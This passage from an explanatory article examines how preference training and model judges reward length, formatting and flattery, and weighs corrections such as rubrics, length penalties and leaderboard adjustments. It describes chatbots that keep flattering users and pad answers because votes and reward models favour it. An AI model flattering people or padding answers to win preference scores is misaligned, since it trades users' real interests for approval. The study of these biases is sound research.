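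This is the strongest experimental result for any of the corrections, but the harm it addresses is false information. The requirement was a single fact, and people learned the truth within minutes. It is less clear what outcome a simulation should show for a chatbot that uses too many headings. To penalise a style that becomes irritating after a month, the simulating model would have to predict how people will feel about it by then, and there is hardly any evidence to train it on. Liang and colleagues say that complicated situations with many stages will need more elaborate forms of hindsight.

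Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, approach long use mathematically. They don't assume that each outcome has a single score, so their method can handle people who vote in circles. A strategy counts as optimal if no rival beats it on average over an unlimited number of steps:

Σ x(z) × x′(z′) × M(z, z′) ≥ 0 for every rival strategy

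Here z is a situation together with the action taken in it, and x(z) is the share of time the strategy spends there. For the rival strategy, these are z′ and x′. M is the share of people who prefer z to z′, minus one half. If three styles beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, the optimal strategy is to use each a third of the time.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal strategy that depends only on the current situation, so the system doesn't have to remember the history. They also show that this strategy can be found fairly efficiently. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, there are 59,049 fixed strategies, but their method needs only 41 variables.

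In this theory, M still compares one moment with another, so if people prefer a flattering reply at every step, the optimal strategy is to keep flattering them. A later harm counts only if the description of the situation includes it and people dislike being in that situation. The proofs also assume that every fixed strategy eventually settles into one recurring set of situations. This excludes a chatbot whose users eventually either leave for good or become permanently dependent on it.

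### Rubrics, checks and stated aims

Developers can also replace some of the votes with written criteria or automatic checks. Soumik tested a rubric that asked model judges to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing between two answers. Compared with simply asking for a verdict, the rubric changed the judges' agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. On a harder test, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.5% with the rubric.

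Asking the judge to reason step by step worked better. Soumik measured style bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 means no bias. Reasoning reduced the bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Soumik combined reasoning with the rubric and repeated each comparison with the order of the two answers swapped, Claude's bias was 0.73, slightly higher than with no correction. This combination also gave Claude its best agreement with people on ordinary pairs, so a judge can become more accurate overall without becoming less biased about style.

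Criteria such as completeness and depth may themselves encourage length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on rubric scores produced padding. Adding a criterion for brevity may help, but then someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a missing detail compared with an unnecessary one, which is the same difficulty as setting a length penalty.

Automatic checks avoid this problem, but they discourage padding only if the developer adds a reward for brevity, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano. Most requests for advice or explanation also have no answer that a program can check.

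A company's stated aims are the weakest correction on their own. OpenAI already aimed to avoid sycophancy in April 2025, but this had little effect when the company wasn't yet testing for it. OpenAI has also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder for outsiders to check because the company hasn't published a measure of it.

### Who could make a correction stick?

A leaderboard can change the incentives for every developer at once by changing how it scores answers. When AlpacaEval introduced its length correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose 20 places, while several open models with much longer answers fell eight places. The correction largely removed the reward for writing at length, without anyone retraining the models. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the old scoring.

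A public body could run such a ranking without having to please the companies it ranks. The French government already backs one, Compar:IA, a site that opened to the public in October 2024 and lets people choose between two anonymous answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses its votes and extends style control from length and formatting to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Many of these features' effects overlap, so it is difficult to tell which feature wins the votes. Even a perfect public ranking would influence only developers who care about their place in it.

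Developers also run private tests on their own users, and no outside body corrects the results. If a company chooses between two versions of a model by raw win rate, the one with longer or warmer answers keeps its advantage even if the public leaderboard is corrected. Similarly, after streaming services adopted loudness normalisation, many record makers kept comparing masters with it switched off.

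A developer may not need outside enforcement if the correction barely lowers a model's win rate. On the conversation data, Park and colleagues' penalised models won slightly more often than the ordinary ones despite writing less, and on the summaries they won slightly less often. Neither difference was statistically significant. These were small models that GPT-4 judged in 2023 or 2024, so the effect on a current product could be different, but the results don't suggest that shorter answers have to lose.

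### Does the pressure move to another feature?

Suppose a developer has removed the reward for length, and judges choose the version with bold type 55% of the time when the content is the same. If half of the reference model's answers contain bold type and β is 0.1, training raises the share to 88%. The length penalty doesn't change this figure if the reward adds the effects of length and bold type together and the two are unrelated in the reference model's answers.

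The pressure can increase if the developer uses the correction as a chance to train harder. At a β of 0.05, the share of answers with bold type would reach 98%. Park and colleagues' models show that this is a realistic concern. Those trained with a length penalty and a low β wrote answers no longer than those of the models with a high β, but they had moved significantly further from the reference model. GPT-4 preferred their answers, and the additional change behind that preference could have been better content, a more appealing style or both.

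A reward model that can't use length may also learn to reward another feature in its place, such as lists. Similarly, lists seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out of its analysis. The correction Bharadwaj and colleagues tested brought reward models closer to human preferences on some features but further from them on others.

Developers can watch for such shifts by measuring features they haven't tried to correct. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) provides a test for several of these, including citations, a confident tone and specific details such as numbers. It controls for length when choosing examples, so a judge's preference for a confident answer can't just be a preference for a longer one. These features may be harder to penalise than length, because the user often needs a citation or a precise number.
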